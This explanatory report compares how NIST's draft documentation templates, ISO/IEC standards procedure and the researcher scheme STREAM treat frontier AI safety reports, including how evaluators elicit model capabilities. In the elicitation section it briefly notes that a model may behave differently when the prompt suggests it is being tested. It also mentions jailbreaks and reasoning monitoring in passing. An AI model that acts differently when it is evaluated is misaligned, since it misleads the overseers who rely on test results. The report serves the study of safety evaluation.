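# Frontier AI safety reports: how standards-body guidance and researcher proposals differ

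## What a frontier safety report is, and who says what it should contain

A frontier AI safety report is a document in which an AI developer describes how it tested a model for dangerous capabilities and unwanted behaviour, what risks it found, which safeguards it added and why it judged the model fit for release. "Frontier" refers to general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Developers usually publish the report on the day they release the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists "model report", "model card", "system card" and "safety card" as labels for the same kind of document. Developers also use these names interchangeably. For example, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) uses the term "model card" in its introduction.

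"Model" and "system" mean different things, even if the titles do not reflect this. A model is the trained parameters and architecture alone, while a system also includes the filters, tools and product around them. In November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sold one model as two products. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. A test of the bare model gives the same result for both products, but a test of what a user can get out of each may well give different results.

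### One report from September 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), has a paragraph on safety, and the rest of the safety information is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The card opens with the tests Anthropic ran under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out which capabilities call for which safeguards. It uses two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns the synthesis of known weapons, and CB-2 concerns the synthesis of novel ones.

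Anthropic places Opus 5.5 at CB-1 and below CB-2 because its results differed only modestly from those of an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and it did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in that model. Those weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can stand in for scarce human experts. Anthropic also reports that it released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological protections it already used on two other models.

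The card treats the model's effect on AI research similarly. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 remains far from replacing its research scientists and engineers, and that internal measures do not show that AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. The company assigns a low chance to catastrophic harm from misalignment, the risk that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend, and gives part of its reasoning in a separate Risk Report of August 2026. Further results cover cyberattacks, everyday harms such as advice on illegal substances, and the model's conduct as an agent carrying out tasks on a computer by itself. Some of these results are unflattering. For example, with the production safeguards switched off, Opus 5.5 refused malicious security requests least often of the models Anthropic compared.

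Anthropic adds that external testing was consistent with its finding on AI research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, evaluated the model on AI research before release and published its summary separately. METR worked under an unpaid agreement and ran its capability tests over ten business days. It used five tasks, one of them a constrained version of a public contest in training a small language model quickly. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final wording. METR also states that it did not assess the model's alignment and that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, so the testing is not outside confirmation of Anthropic's threshold judgement.

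Crossing a threshold does not by itself stop a release. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released the model, with stronger protections, and had said beforehand that only a group of testers would at first get its most advanced cybersecurity functions. Its policy also required safeguards for use inside the company. A safety report therefore supports decisions about whether to release a model, who gets access to which functions, which filters apply, and in some cases whether the developer's own staff may use the model yet.

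The text may also change after the day of the decision. By the end of September, OpenAI had revised the Astra card several times. It expanded the stated limitations of its alignment tests and corrected a set of health results after finding that it had misconfigured the test.

### Readers, and where the form comes from

McCaslin and colleagues say that governments and independent experts need the evidence in these reports to avoid too much or too little caution, and to prepare for dangerous capabilities before they arrive. Other developers and evaluators can learn from the methods. *The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency*, by Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, discusses AI documentation in general. It adds the people who build on a model, the communities it may affect, and the developer's own teams, who have to reflect on their choices in order to write them down.

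Some outsiders read the system cards very closely. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of a safety index, records which details of method the developers disclose and cites the cards by page number. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz goes through new cards section by section and argues with their conclusions. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), he accepted Anthropic's judgement that Claude Mythos 5.2 stays below CB-2, but complained that outsiders can't tell what higher score would have crossed the line. He rejected Anthropic's judgement on whether AI is speeding up its own research enough to trigger another threshold, citing a METR estimate that the work was going about 1.9 times as fast, possibly up to three times. The estimate was for a different internal model, which he considers reasonably close in capability, so his objection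 is strong but not conclusive. He could make it only because Anthropic had published the judgement and some of the grounds for it.

Comparing developers is harder. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, tried to compare the September 2026 releases and found that companies often test different things, and that two companies reporting the same benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a score) may use different versions, tools or settings. McCaslin and colleagues give an example from OpenAI's report on its o3 model, for which OpenAI turned a published multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols into open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. The new version may be a better test, but its scores aren't directly comparable with scores on the published one, and readers can allow for the change only if the developer documents it well.

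The format is older than the worry about catastrophic risk. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed "model cards" in 2019 as a way for developers to set out a model's basic details, its performance and other information relevant to risk. Similar proposals included datasheets for datasets and "nutrition labels" for data. Chmielinski and colleagues, who include Mitchell, trace part of the inspiration to industries such as electronics and drug manufacturing, where standardised product documentation was already normal. Frontier developers kept the name but cover much more in their cards. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the assessment against the company's capability thresholds begins on page 71, after chapters on jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), alignment and the monitoring of the model's reasoning. The layout also changes from one card to the next, and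 OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published two months later, has the threshold assessment near the front.

### Four kinds of guidance

Advice on what a safety report should contain comes from four kinds of sources. The practical difference between them is who has to agree before a text counts as adopted.

Committees write formal consensus standards. The main one for AI is SC 42, a joint subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), in which national committees represent their countries. A text becomes a standard there only if there is general agreement and sustained objections have been properly handled.

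Government agencies also write guidance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, publishes drafts for public comment and then decides what goes into the final version. In July 2026 it issued a draft of *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (NIST AI 300-1; Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) and took comments until 16 September.

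NIST wrote this draft after consulting stakeholders, and it is not a consensus standard. Subtitled "An AI Standards 'Zero Draft'", it follows ISO/IEC's drafting conventions so that it can move more easily into that process later. Under the plan it describes, NIST first revises the text in response to comments and publishes a final version. NIST then submits that version to INCITS/AI, the private sector-led committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If INCITS/AI proposes it as a new project and SC 42 accepts the proposal, the ordinary work of reaching consensus begins, with NIST as "just one voice among many". ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute, likewise describes the end product of NIST's work as a proposal for a standard. Whatever SC 42 might eventually adopt could differ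 a good deal from the July text, so the draft is evidence of what NIST wrote and cannot show what a committee would agree to.

A third group of texts comes from industry bodies and multistakeholder organisations. The Frontier Model Forum is an association of companies that build frontier models, and the Partnership on AI brings companies together with academic and civil society groups. Each publishes under its own name and sets its own procedure for approving a text. They publish technical material as well as general principles. For example, McCaslin and colleagues refer readers to a Forum publication that classifies methods of testing for biological risk.

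Lastly, researchers publish proposals under their own names. The most important example here is STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues' scheme for reporting chemical and biological tests. Its eight authors include people at the research institute GovAI, METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and Stanford University. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies, but the experts did not vote on it. The authors can change the text when they see fit, and they call the current one "version 1". Although the S in STREAM stands for "Standard", it is not a standard as ISO and IEC define the word.

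### Shall, should, may, can

Standards writers give four ordinary verbs fixed meanings, and much of the comparison depends on those meanings. Amironesei and Dunietz explain the ISO/IEC usage in their foreword.

| Verb | What the provision is | Effect on a claim of conformity if a developer does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| shall | a requirement | the claim is false |
| should | a recommendation, advised but not mandatory | none |
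| may | a permission, with no advice either way | none |
| can | a statement of what is possible or technically feasible | none, since there is nothing to follow |

A developer who claims conformity with a standard claims to have met every requirement in it. Suppose that, under a standard, a report *shall* state how many questions a test had and *should* state how many times the developer ran the test. A developer who reports only the number of questions can truthfully claim conformity, but one who reports only the runs cannot. Because a developer could ignore every "should" in a long document and still conform, the list of topics a standard mentions is a poor guide to what it requires.

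The word "shall" in such a text does not create a legal duty. Amironesei and Dunietz stress that their document is for voluntary use and that its requirements determine only whether an adopter's claim of conformity is valid, so a developer who makes no such claim has not violated them. Conformity also does not show that a model is safe, because a developer could meet every documentation requirement in a report on a dangerous model. STREAM, the researchers' scheme, has the same limit because McCaslin and colleagues designed it to judge the quality of reporting, not of the tests themselves.

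### What there is to compare

The rest of this report uses three terms repeatedly. Capability elicitation is evaluators' use of prompts, tools and settings to bring out what a model can do. Uncertainty is how far a measured score might be from the true value. Evaluators often express it as a confidence interval, a range computed by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated samples. A safety argument is the reasoning that leads from test results and safeguards to the conclusion that a system is safe enough in a stated setting.

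Some official guidance is highly technical, so whether committees and agencies write in generalities while researchers write precise checklists has to be checked point by point in the documents. How much detail does each text require, and how much does it only recommend? Would a developer who followed it have to disclose how hard its evaluators tried to elicit a capability, or how uncertain the resulting scores are? Must the developer give an argument for safety, or are results enough? Which risks does the text cover, and does it address only the model or the whole system that people use? Who, if anyone, can enforce it? If texts written by consensus turn out to be more general, what in the process makes them so?

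## How much detail each text requires

A reporting provision is specific if two people who read the same report could agree, without asking the developer, on whether the report meets it. When McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM, they avoided questions such as whether a report describes how a test was developed, because a developer could satisfy such a question with almost any sentence about the test's origins. They preferred to ask whether the report describes the subject experience of the people who wrote the questions and states whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key.

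In NIST's July 2026 draft, Amironesei and Dunietz recommend that documentation be "as extensive and detailed as needed for the purpose", which nobody can check from the report alone because the developer decides what the purpose is. They also recommend, but don't require, that developers state which of their evaluation methods are fully automated, which people carry out, and which involve both. Two readers could quickly agree on whether a report does this.

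### NIST's eight fields

The NIST draft centres on two templates, one for documenting datasets and one for documenting models. The model template has eight root fields, the top-level headings under which the developer enters its information. Amironesei and Dunietz mark each field as required, recommended or optional. They also attach a default profile, a fuller version of the template that raises the requirement level of several fields.

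| Root field | What goes in it | Base template | Default profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying Descriptors | which model this is | required | required |
| Intended Use | the applications the developer designed it for | optional | recommended |
| Usage Rights and Restrictions | licence and terms | optional | required if outsiders use the model under specific terms, otherwise recommended |
| Design | architecture, inputs and outputs | optional | recommended |
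| Training | training methods and data | optional | recommended |
| Evaluation | evidence of quality and fitness for use | optional | recommended |
| Maintenance and Monitoring | updates, oversight and retirement after release | optional | recommended |
| Governance | the organisation's policies and practices | recommended | recommended |

The base template requires the developer to fill in only the identifying field, and the only condition is that a reader can tell which model the document describes. Two readers would normally agree on whether the field meets that condition. The developer can leave out the Evaluation field. If included, it *may* contain evaluation protocols and datasets, analyses of risk, numerical results and qualitative analysis, but the base template recommends none of these.

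The template also has binding rules about where information goes. Each field must contain only material that matches its description. If a report contains information that fits one of the eight fields, it must include that field and put the information, or a reference to it, there. A developer therefore need not publish test results, but if it does, the report must include or reference them under Evaluation.

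Read literally, these rules would exclude a system card organized into its developer's own chapters, like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, however many test results it contained, but could allow a page with little more than the model's name. The developer could easily fix this by adding a cover sheet that lists NIST's headings and refers from each one to the relevant chapter, since a field may consist of references to other documents. Deciding what belongs under each heading takes some judgement, and NIST asks reviewers of the draft whether the fields are distinct enough.

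### What a profile can add

The base template is deliberately loose because it has to suit every kind of AI model and organisation. Anyone may write a profile that tightens it for an industry, a type of model, a level of risk or a region with its own rules. In Amironesei and Dunietz's example, a profile for medical datasets would probably require a privacy policy, while one for astronomical images would leave it optional.

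A profile can add new root fields and subfields, make fields required in some or all cases, and set detailed conditions on what they contain. It can raise the status of any of the eight root fields but not lower it, and it can't contradict the base template. A developer who claims conformity has to say whether the claim refers to the base template or a particular profile. A reader who knows only that a report "conforms to the NIST template" can't tell how much detail the report had to include.

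The default profile for models draws on what stakeholders told NIST they commonly need. It has 71 entries by a count of the table, including eight root fields and 63 subfields. Only three are required in all cases: the identifying field itself, a short description of the model, and a version number for the document. (The draft prints the version number's designation in the wrong column.) Another six are required under stated conditions, 17 are recommended, 17 more are recommended under stated conditions, and 28 are optional.

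The conditional requirements are mostly administrative. They include the licence, if outsiders use the model on set terms, and the retirement date, if the developer has planned one. The only one about testing requires a developer who documents results separately for more than one task to label each group of results with its task. This applies only once the developer has decided to publish the results.

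If a report mentions a dataset that the developer used for training or testing, it must also document that dataset using NIST's dataset profile. A developer may relax this requirement where it lacks the information or can't reveal it, which would often be the case for private tests on dangerous biology.

Some conditions are hard for a reader to check. The default profile recommends an analysis of risks if people have publicly documented negative impacts and traced them to this model or "similar models". Two readers could disagree about which models are similar. If the harm people worry about has not happened yet, the condition may not be met. The recommendation to describe technical limitations depends on whether the developer knows of unsuitable uses that people are likely to try, and an outsider can't see what the developer knows.

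The default profile is quite detailed in places. For testing by outside parties, it suggests giving the testers' identity and affiliation, the kind and scope of the testing, and the conditions of access, such as whether the testers could reach the model only through an API. This field is optional, although readers would need the information to judge how much weight an outside test deserves.

### STREAM's 28 criteria

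STREAM covers a much narrower subject, benchmark tests of chemical and biological capability, in more depth. McCaslin and colleagues started from a checklist that one of them, Luca Righetti, had written for analysing developers' test reports. The three lead authors each built on it separately, drawing on the shortcomings they had seen in recent model reports, and then merged their drafts. They revised the text again after comments from the 23 outside experts, who knew about transparency standards, the design of chemical and biological tests, or research on misuse.

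The result has 28 criteria in six groups: three on the threat a test relates to, nine on how the developer built and graded the test, three on eliciting the model's capabilities, three on its performance, five on the human or other baseline, and five on interpreting the results. Six of the nine criteria on construction and grading apply only if the answers need judging, three for human graders and three for automated ones. Three of the five baseline criteria apply if people also took the test, and the other two apply if nobody did. A multiple-choice test with no human baseline therefore has 19 applicable criteria, while an open-ended test with human graders and a human baseline has 23.

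Each criterion has a minimum requirement and further requirements for full credit. For human graders, the minimum is to state their qualifications and any institutional affiliation, and full credit also calls for their number and how the developer recruited them. A report gets one point if it contains all of the minimum and "all or most" of the rest, half a point if it meets only the minimum, and no points if it falls short of the minimum. McCaslin and colleagues think a report gives outsiders enough to scrutinise the tests only if it earns the full point on every criterion. They kept the half points because a partial account is still useful and they wanted to recognise developers who make an honest attempt.

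Each criterion comes with an explanation of why the information matters and an invented passage that shows very good reporting. A three-page template provides sentences with gaps, which a developer fills in with details such as the number of questions and whether graders knew whose answers they were marking. Details that all the tests share appear once. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. The total can still be large, since a report on six multiple-choice tests has at least 84 test-level criteria to meet, plus the five on interpretation.

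The table compares the default NIST profile with STREAM on some details of a single test. "Minimum" means that a report without that detail scores zero on the relevant STREAM criterion.

| Detail of a test | NIST default profile | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| The model's score | recommended | minimum |
| Number of questions | optional, as the size of the test dataset | minimum |
| A sample question and answer | no field for it | minimum |
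| Who wrote the test | recommended, as the authors of the dataset | minimum |
| Whether people or software did the evaluating | recommended | minimum for open-ended tests, with details of the graders |
| What outside evaluators did and what access they had | optional, with a list of suggested details | a brief mention, for full credit, if their work influenced the conclusion |

STREAM also requires all the information to be in the report itself. If a benchmark's creators published human experts' scores in their own paper, a developer who uses the benchmark gets no credit for those scores unless its report repeats them. NIST lets developers fill a field with a reference instead. References keep a report short, but readers may have to gather the evidence from several places and can easily miss part of it.

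STREAM lets a developer withhold details that would help an attacker if the developer shows them to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes a statement from that party in the report. Parts of the researchers' checklist build on work by the industry whose reports it is used to grade. McCaslin and colleagues cite a March 2025 brief on reporting tiers for biological evaluations from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, when they advise developers to weigh the hazards of publication and when they explain that a developer can black out parts of a sample question. They also cite a Forum report on capability assessments for the idea of asking experts which scores would be worrying when there is no human baseline.

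### A report of two lines

An invented example makes the difference easier to see. Suppose that a company called Tamarack AI publishes the following document and nothing else.

> Identifying Descriptors: Tamarack AI released Tamarack 3, version 3.1, on 4 May 2026.
>
> Usage Rights and Restrictions: Customers may use the model under the Tamarack Customer Licence, version 2 (link), which prohibits resale.

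This conforms to NIST's base template. It fills the one required field, and a reader can tell which model it describes. The licence information is in the optional field where it belongs. The company left out Governance, which is recommended but not required.

To conform to the default profile, Tamarack AI has to add a version number for the document and a short description of the model, for which "a large language model" would probably do. The profile also requires the licence, because customers use the model on set terms, but the document already includes it. If the company had planned a date for retiring the model, it would have to give that too. It could then truthfully claim conformity without saying whether it had tested the model.

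Amironesei and Dunietz write in the draft that developers should fill in recommended fields under most circumstances. A company that followed the recommendations as well as the requirements would produce a much fuller report than one that met only the requirements, but readers could not tell from a claim of conformity which kind of report they had.

The document does badly on STREAM. It gets no points on the five interpretation criteria, which apply to a report as a whole. For example, it doesn't draw a conclusion about chemical or biological risk or say what evidence would have changed that conclusion. The other criteria apply to each test separately, and the document contains no tests to score.

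Now suppose the company adds a sentence: "Tamarack 3 correctly answered 41 of the 100 multiple-choice questions in our virology test." Under NIST's rules, the company must put this under Evaluation, and the report still conforms. Under STREAM, 19 criteria now apply. The report earns one point for the number of questions, assuming these were the whole test, another for the answer format, and at least half a point for the score. It earns nothing on the other 16 criteria, because the company doesn't say who might misuse such knowledge, who wrote the questions, which safeguards were on, how uncertain the score is, or how well a virologist would do.

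The total is two and a half points out of 19, or perhaps three. For full credit on the score, the company has to present the figure clearly, which it does, and briefly explain why it chose that statistic, which it doesn't. It is debatable whether meeting one of two requirements counts as meeting "most" of them, so two graders could differ by half a point even in a case this simple.

NIST's rules would allow a profile for frontier models to close most of this gap. The profile could make Evaluation compulsory and add a required subfield for each of STREAM's criteria without changing the base template. STREAM's single-document requirement might be harder to include, because the template expressly permits references and a profile that banned them could count as contradicting it. Developers could also still choose to claim conformity to an easier profile.

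### Full marks for a poor test

STREAM grades how well a developer describes a test, even if the test itself is bad. Suppose Tamarack AI tests its model with ten easy questions that an employee with no training in biology wrote in an afternoon. It reports the number of questions and the employee's lack of qualifications. It also states that nobody checked the answer key, that it had no time to run variations of the test, that its staff had three hours to consider the results, and that it did not register its interpretation in advance. Each of these admissions counts towards the score because, on these points, a developer need only state what it did or didn't do. Where STREAM calls for a justification, the grader checks only that there is one, not whether it is sound.

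McCaslin and colleagues openly accept that a report can meet their standard even if its evaluations are "highly flawed", as long as outsiders have the information to notice. This is a reasonable defence, because anyone who read the Tamarack report would see that the test was worthless, whereas a reader who learned only that the model "passed our virology test" could not. But people may quote the score without reading the report. They may also underrate a careful test, because it gets a low score if the developer describes it in two sentences.

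Omission is harder for the scheme to deal with. Graders score only the tests in the report, so a developer that leaves out a badly documented test also avoids the low grades for it. One criterion works against this by requiring developers, for full credit, to describe any other important evidence behind their conclusion. But some criteria, such as the one on major limitations in a test's relevance to a threat, only require information "where applicable". McCaslin and colleagues concede that outsiders will often be unable to tell when a developer should have reported something under these criteria and didn't, so the score may not change.

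### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published between April and June 2025. All three predate STREAM, so the results describe what developers did on their own initiative. The results probably overstate how detailed the industry's reports are, because Reed and colleagues picked reports that were among the most detailed of the time and left out companies that had published no report on their main model or too little to compare.

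Two of the three researchers separately graded most of the tests against STREAM's detailed checklist and noted the passages that supported each grade. Only one of them made the initial assessment of the Gemini report. All three then reviewed the grades together, settled most disagreements by consensus and a few by majority vote, and sent the results to the companies' safety teams for comment. Their totals are out of 23 criteria, while STREAM lists 28, most likely because they counted alternatives, such as human and automated grading, as a single criterion.

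Across all the reports, 16 of those 23 criteria were at least partly met for at least one test, and eight of the 16 were fully met. The reporting on individual tests met far fewer. In the o3 report, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best result for Claude Opus 4 was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's for Gemini was 5 of 19.

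The three companies omitted different details. All used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model must work out what went wrong in a laboratory experiment. Google DeepMind published labelled confidence intervals for its result but not the scores of human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic published the experts' scores but not labelled confidence intervals. Reed and colleagues conclude that developers could improve a good deal by copying each other. Some missing facts, such as the number of questions or the experts' scores, are in the paper that introduced the benchmark, so neither secrecy nor cost explains why a developer would leave them out.

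Reed and colleagues also show what readers miss when a report leaves out human scores. Google DeepMind had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, and its charts showed a modest improvement on each of six tests. When Reed's team added human experts' scores, the new model was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. This gives a very different picture to a reader who wants to know whether the model could replace scarce expertise. On the virology test, however, the experts had taken a harder version than the model, so their score understates how well they would have done on the model's version.

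The o3 report shows how much the answer format can matter. OpenAI used a version of the virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later tested both models in the format it recommends, which requires them to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier version may have hidden real progress in a dangerous skill. OpenAI stated which format it used, but it could not have noted that this differed from SecureBio's recommendation, which came out after the o3 report. Still, a reader who doesn't know that the format can have this effect will probably conclude from the equal scores that o3 was no better than o1.

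All three reports left the same seven criteria unmet. Most notably, they lacked sample questions, a full account of elicitation, and a concrete statement of which results would have led to a different conclusion. The lack of sample questions matters most when a test is private. For example, Anthropic reported on 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions" for Claude Opus 4, but readers could not tell whether the questions required recalling facts or planning a sequence of steps.

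Developers may have had reasons for these gaps. A sample question could help an attacker, or end up in the training data of later models and spoil the test, and the details of elicitation may be commercially valuable. Reed and colleagues answer that a single question reveals little, and that a developer can black out the name of a pathogen and still show how hard the question is, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study of biological threats. For elicitation, they suggest that the developer show the full details to an outside party, which could then publicly confirm that the work followed good practice. They also acknowledge that developers may not have thought to include these details.

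Three reports from one season are a small sample, and the models are now old. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, but they did not measure this. Their findings can't be applied to the system cards of autumn 2026, and they don't cover cyberattacks or trials in which people attempt a task with and without a model's help.

The exercise also tests STREAM itself. McCaslin and colleagues wanted independent reviewers to reach similar conclusions in most cases, and had five people grade two reports with a nearly final version. They adjusted the wording afterwards but don't report how often the five agreed, although under STREAM, developers who use human graders should publish that figure. Reed and colleagues, all three of whom also worked on STREAM, could not avoid some subjective judgement, and they expect that reasonable people would dispute some of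 their grades. They needed meetings and sometimes a vote to settle the grades, so readers who had no part in writing STREAM will probably disagree more often. Reed and colleagues have published their reasons for each grade, so other people could grade the same three reports and count the disagreements.

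## Reporting how a model's capabilities were elicited

Suppose Tamarack AI, the invented company, really did give its model 100 virology questions and count 41 correct answers. The model, Tamarack 3, may have been capable of answering many more. Perhaps the instructions were unclear, the model ran out of room to work through the harder questions, or it refused the ones that sounded dangerous. The company would publish the same number in each case, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the model knows little virology.

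High scores are easier to interpret than low ones, because a model that solves a hard problem has shown it can, unless it had seen the answer before or cheated. A failure doesn't show that the model would also fail under other conditions. McCaslin and colleagues note that readers of model reports often can't tell whether a poor result comes from the model's limits, weak elicitation or safeguards that lowered the score.

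Elicitation matters in a safety report because developers cite low scores as grounds for release. If users later elicit stronger capabilities than the evaluators did, the scores didn't justify the release. The danger is greatest for models whose parameters anyone can download, because outsiders can keep improving them and the developer often can't withdraw them.

In its *Best Practice* of July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science defines elicitation as unlocking or enhancing a trained model's abilities so that evaluators can measure them at the level their question calls for. Evaluators need to elicit a model's best performance to find out whether it could help someone build a weapon, but they need ordinary settings to find out how a customer-service model will perform in everyday use.

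### What moves a score

Evaluators can change a result considerably without changing the model, most obviously by rewording the prompt. They may rewrite instructions to remove an ambiguity, or put a question in the format the model handles best. Strict grading can also hide ability, for example by marking a correct answer wrong because it is in different units.

The answer format also affects scores, as o3's two results on the virology test showed. Asking for all the correct answers made the questions harder without eliciting more of the model's ability, but a reader who sees only a percentage can't tell whether a lower score comes from a harder format or weaker elicitation.

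With many models, evaluators choose how much reasoning the model does before it answers. They also limit how many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) it can use on a task. More reasoning generally raises scores and costs, but the Network warns that the gain varies by subject and can be especially large in advanced mathematics. The Network also refers evaluators to work by the UK's AI Security Institute in which higher token limits led to higher success rates on cyber tasks.

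Tools such as web search can also help, as can scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it plan, call tools and work through many steps. McCaslin and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Davidson and colleagues that scaffolding, step-by-step prompting and training in tool use could each raise a model's benchmark results enough to rival those of much larger models.

McCaslin and colleagues also give a table of invented results to show developers how to report such differences. The model scores 47.3% under standard conditions, 52.6% with extra scaffolding, and 63.7% when the evaluators also raise the time and token limits and count only the best of five runs. Because the last step changes both the limits and the scoring, a reader can't tell how much of the extra 11.1 points came from the higher limits and how much from picking the best run. A developer using this layout for real data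 would do better to add a row that changes only one of them.

Repeated attempts can raise one model's score more than another's, even when both score the same on a single try. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each problem on each independent try. Its chance of solving a problem at least once in *k* tries, which evaluators call pass@k, is 1 − (1 − 0.2)^*k*, or 67% for five tries. Another model might always solve one problem in five and never solve the rest. It also averages 20% on a single try, but its score after five tries is still 20%.

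The relevant figure depends on who might misuse the model. Having five answers is much more useful to someone who can check each one, for instance by running a program to see if it works, than to someone who can't tell a good laboratory protocol from a bad one.

Refusals can make a score understate a model's capability. If Tamarack 3 refused 30 of the 100 virology questions, its 41 correct answers came from 70 attempts, a success rate of 59%. It might not have achieved that rate on the whole test, though, because the refused questions may have been harder or easier than the others.

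Refusals may be rare on some tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, which Scale AI released in October 2026. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models and found that they answered in most cases, even when they recognised that a question was potentially dual-use. But this finding covers only one test, so readers of another test's score still need to know how many questions the model refused on that test.

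Some influences on results are hard for evaluators to notice. The Network warns that companies hosting the same model may run it at lower numerical precision or with a lower limit on text length, and that bugs in the hosting software can weaken it further. Results vary between runs even with the temperature set to zero. A model may also behave differently when the prompt suggests it is being tested, and evaluators can't rule this out just because the model didn't mention it.

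The Network's main remedy is to read the transcripts, especially those of failed runs. A transcript can show that a model misread the instructions, put its answer in the wrong format or avoided the question without openly refusing. It can also show that a high score came from a shortcut, such as looking up the answers online.

### What researchers want in the report

Three of STREAM's 28 criteria concern elicitation. One requires a report to state, at minimum, which versions of the model the developer tested, whether any was identical to the released model, and whether each had full or reduced safeguards. If the developer tested only earlier or different versions, full credit also requires an estimate of how much their capabilities differ from the released model's. No established method exists for this estimate, so McCaslin and colleagues accept a short description in words.

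Under the criterion on safeguards, a report should state which safeguards were active during each test and, where relevant, how much refusals affected the result, for example by counting the questions refused. McCaslin and colleagues think that developers should ideally test models both with and without safeguards. The version with safeguards sometimes scores higher, as it did in two chemical and biological tests in OpenAI's report on o1. A developer that tested only the version without safeguards could therefore underestimate what the model can do.

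The remaining criterion covers the methods. At minimum, the report must list for each test how the evaluators prompted the model, how they generated and selected its answers, and whether it had tools or scaffolding. For full credit, the report must describe these methods in "a high degree of detail", including how the evaluators designed the prompts, example prompts if possible, the limits on time or tokens, and the settings that control randomness. If the evaluators gave the model extra training for the test, they should describe the training data. McCaslin and colleagues argue that readers learn very little from a mention of "custom fine-tuning" without that description.

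Elsewhere, McCaslin and colleagues tried to avoid phrases like "a high degree of detail", since two graders could easily disagree on what counts. Here, the list that follows the phrase makes the criterion workable. A grader can check whether a report gives a token limit, even if it is debatable whether the report describes prompt design fully enough.

In their example answer, a fictional developer reports that six full-time researchers worked on elicitation for eight weeks, with help from outside specialists, and that the model could write twice as much per answer as in the released product. Figures on effort give readers a rough idea of how much capability may remain undiscovered. METR, by comparison, had ten business days for its capability tests of Claude Opus 5.5. If two teams are equally skilled, a model's failure after ten days of outside testing is weaker evidence that it lacks an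 ability than the same failure after eight weeks of testing by a large team.

Other researchers have asked for much the same information. McCaslin and colleagues describe a 2025 checklist in which Paskov, Byun and colleagues at the policy institute RAND call on evaluators to specify their prompting techniques and computing budgets and to register their analysis in advance. The checklist is mainly a guide to running a rigorous test, and reporting is one part of it. METR has also published an example protocol for testing AI agents, and the Network refers evaluators to it for questions such as how to design the scaffolding.

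### NIST's draft on benchmark tests

Official bodies have also written about elicitation in some depth. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released the first public draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2) on 30 January 2026. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. Its practices are voluntary and, according to NIST's accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draw on CAISI's work with leading US developers and on research in measurement science. NIST took comments until 31 March.

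NIST's draft calls elicitation "performance optimization", so readers who search it for "elicitation" could wrongly conclude that NIST had ignored the subject. The Network relies on the draft for further detail on adjusting prompts, choosing settings and scoring answers. In July 2026 it still linked to the January version, so NIST had probably not finished a final one by then.

NIST wrote AI 800-2 mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI systems, but expects it to help other readers of test results too. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), by a little-known group called The Box Commons, urges NIST to pay more attention to those readers, arguing that test results increasingly inform insurance and regulatory compliance. An underwriter needs to know how evaluators obtained a score, but probably doesn't need instructions for reproducing it.

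### Ten members and a rule of thumb

The Network's document builds on NIST's. The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Kenya. They wrote the document to give third-party evaluators, who test other organisations' models, more specific advice than already existed, particularly on elicitation.

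Evaluators who use one prompt for every model get comparable scores, but they may underrate a model that the prompt doesn't suit. They learn more about what each model can do by finding its best prompt, though differences in score may then partly reflect how hard they worked on each one. The Network recommends that evaluators always grade answers in the same way and choose how far to standardise the prompts and settings based on the purpose of the test.

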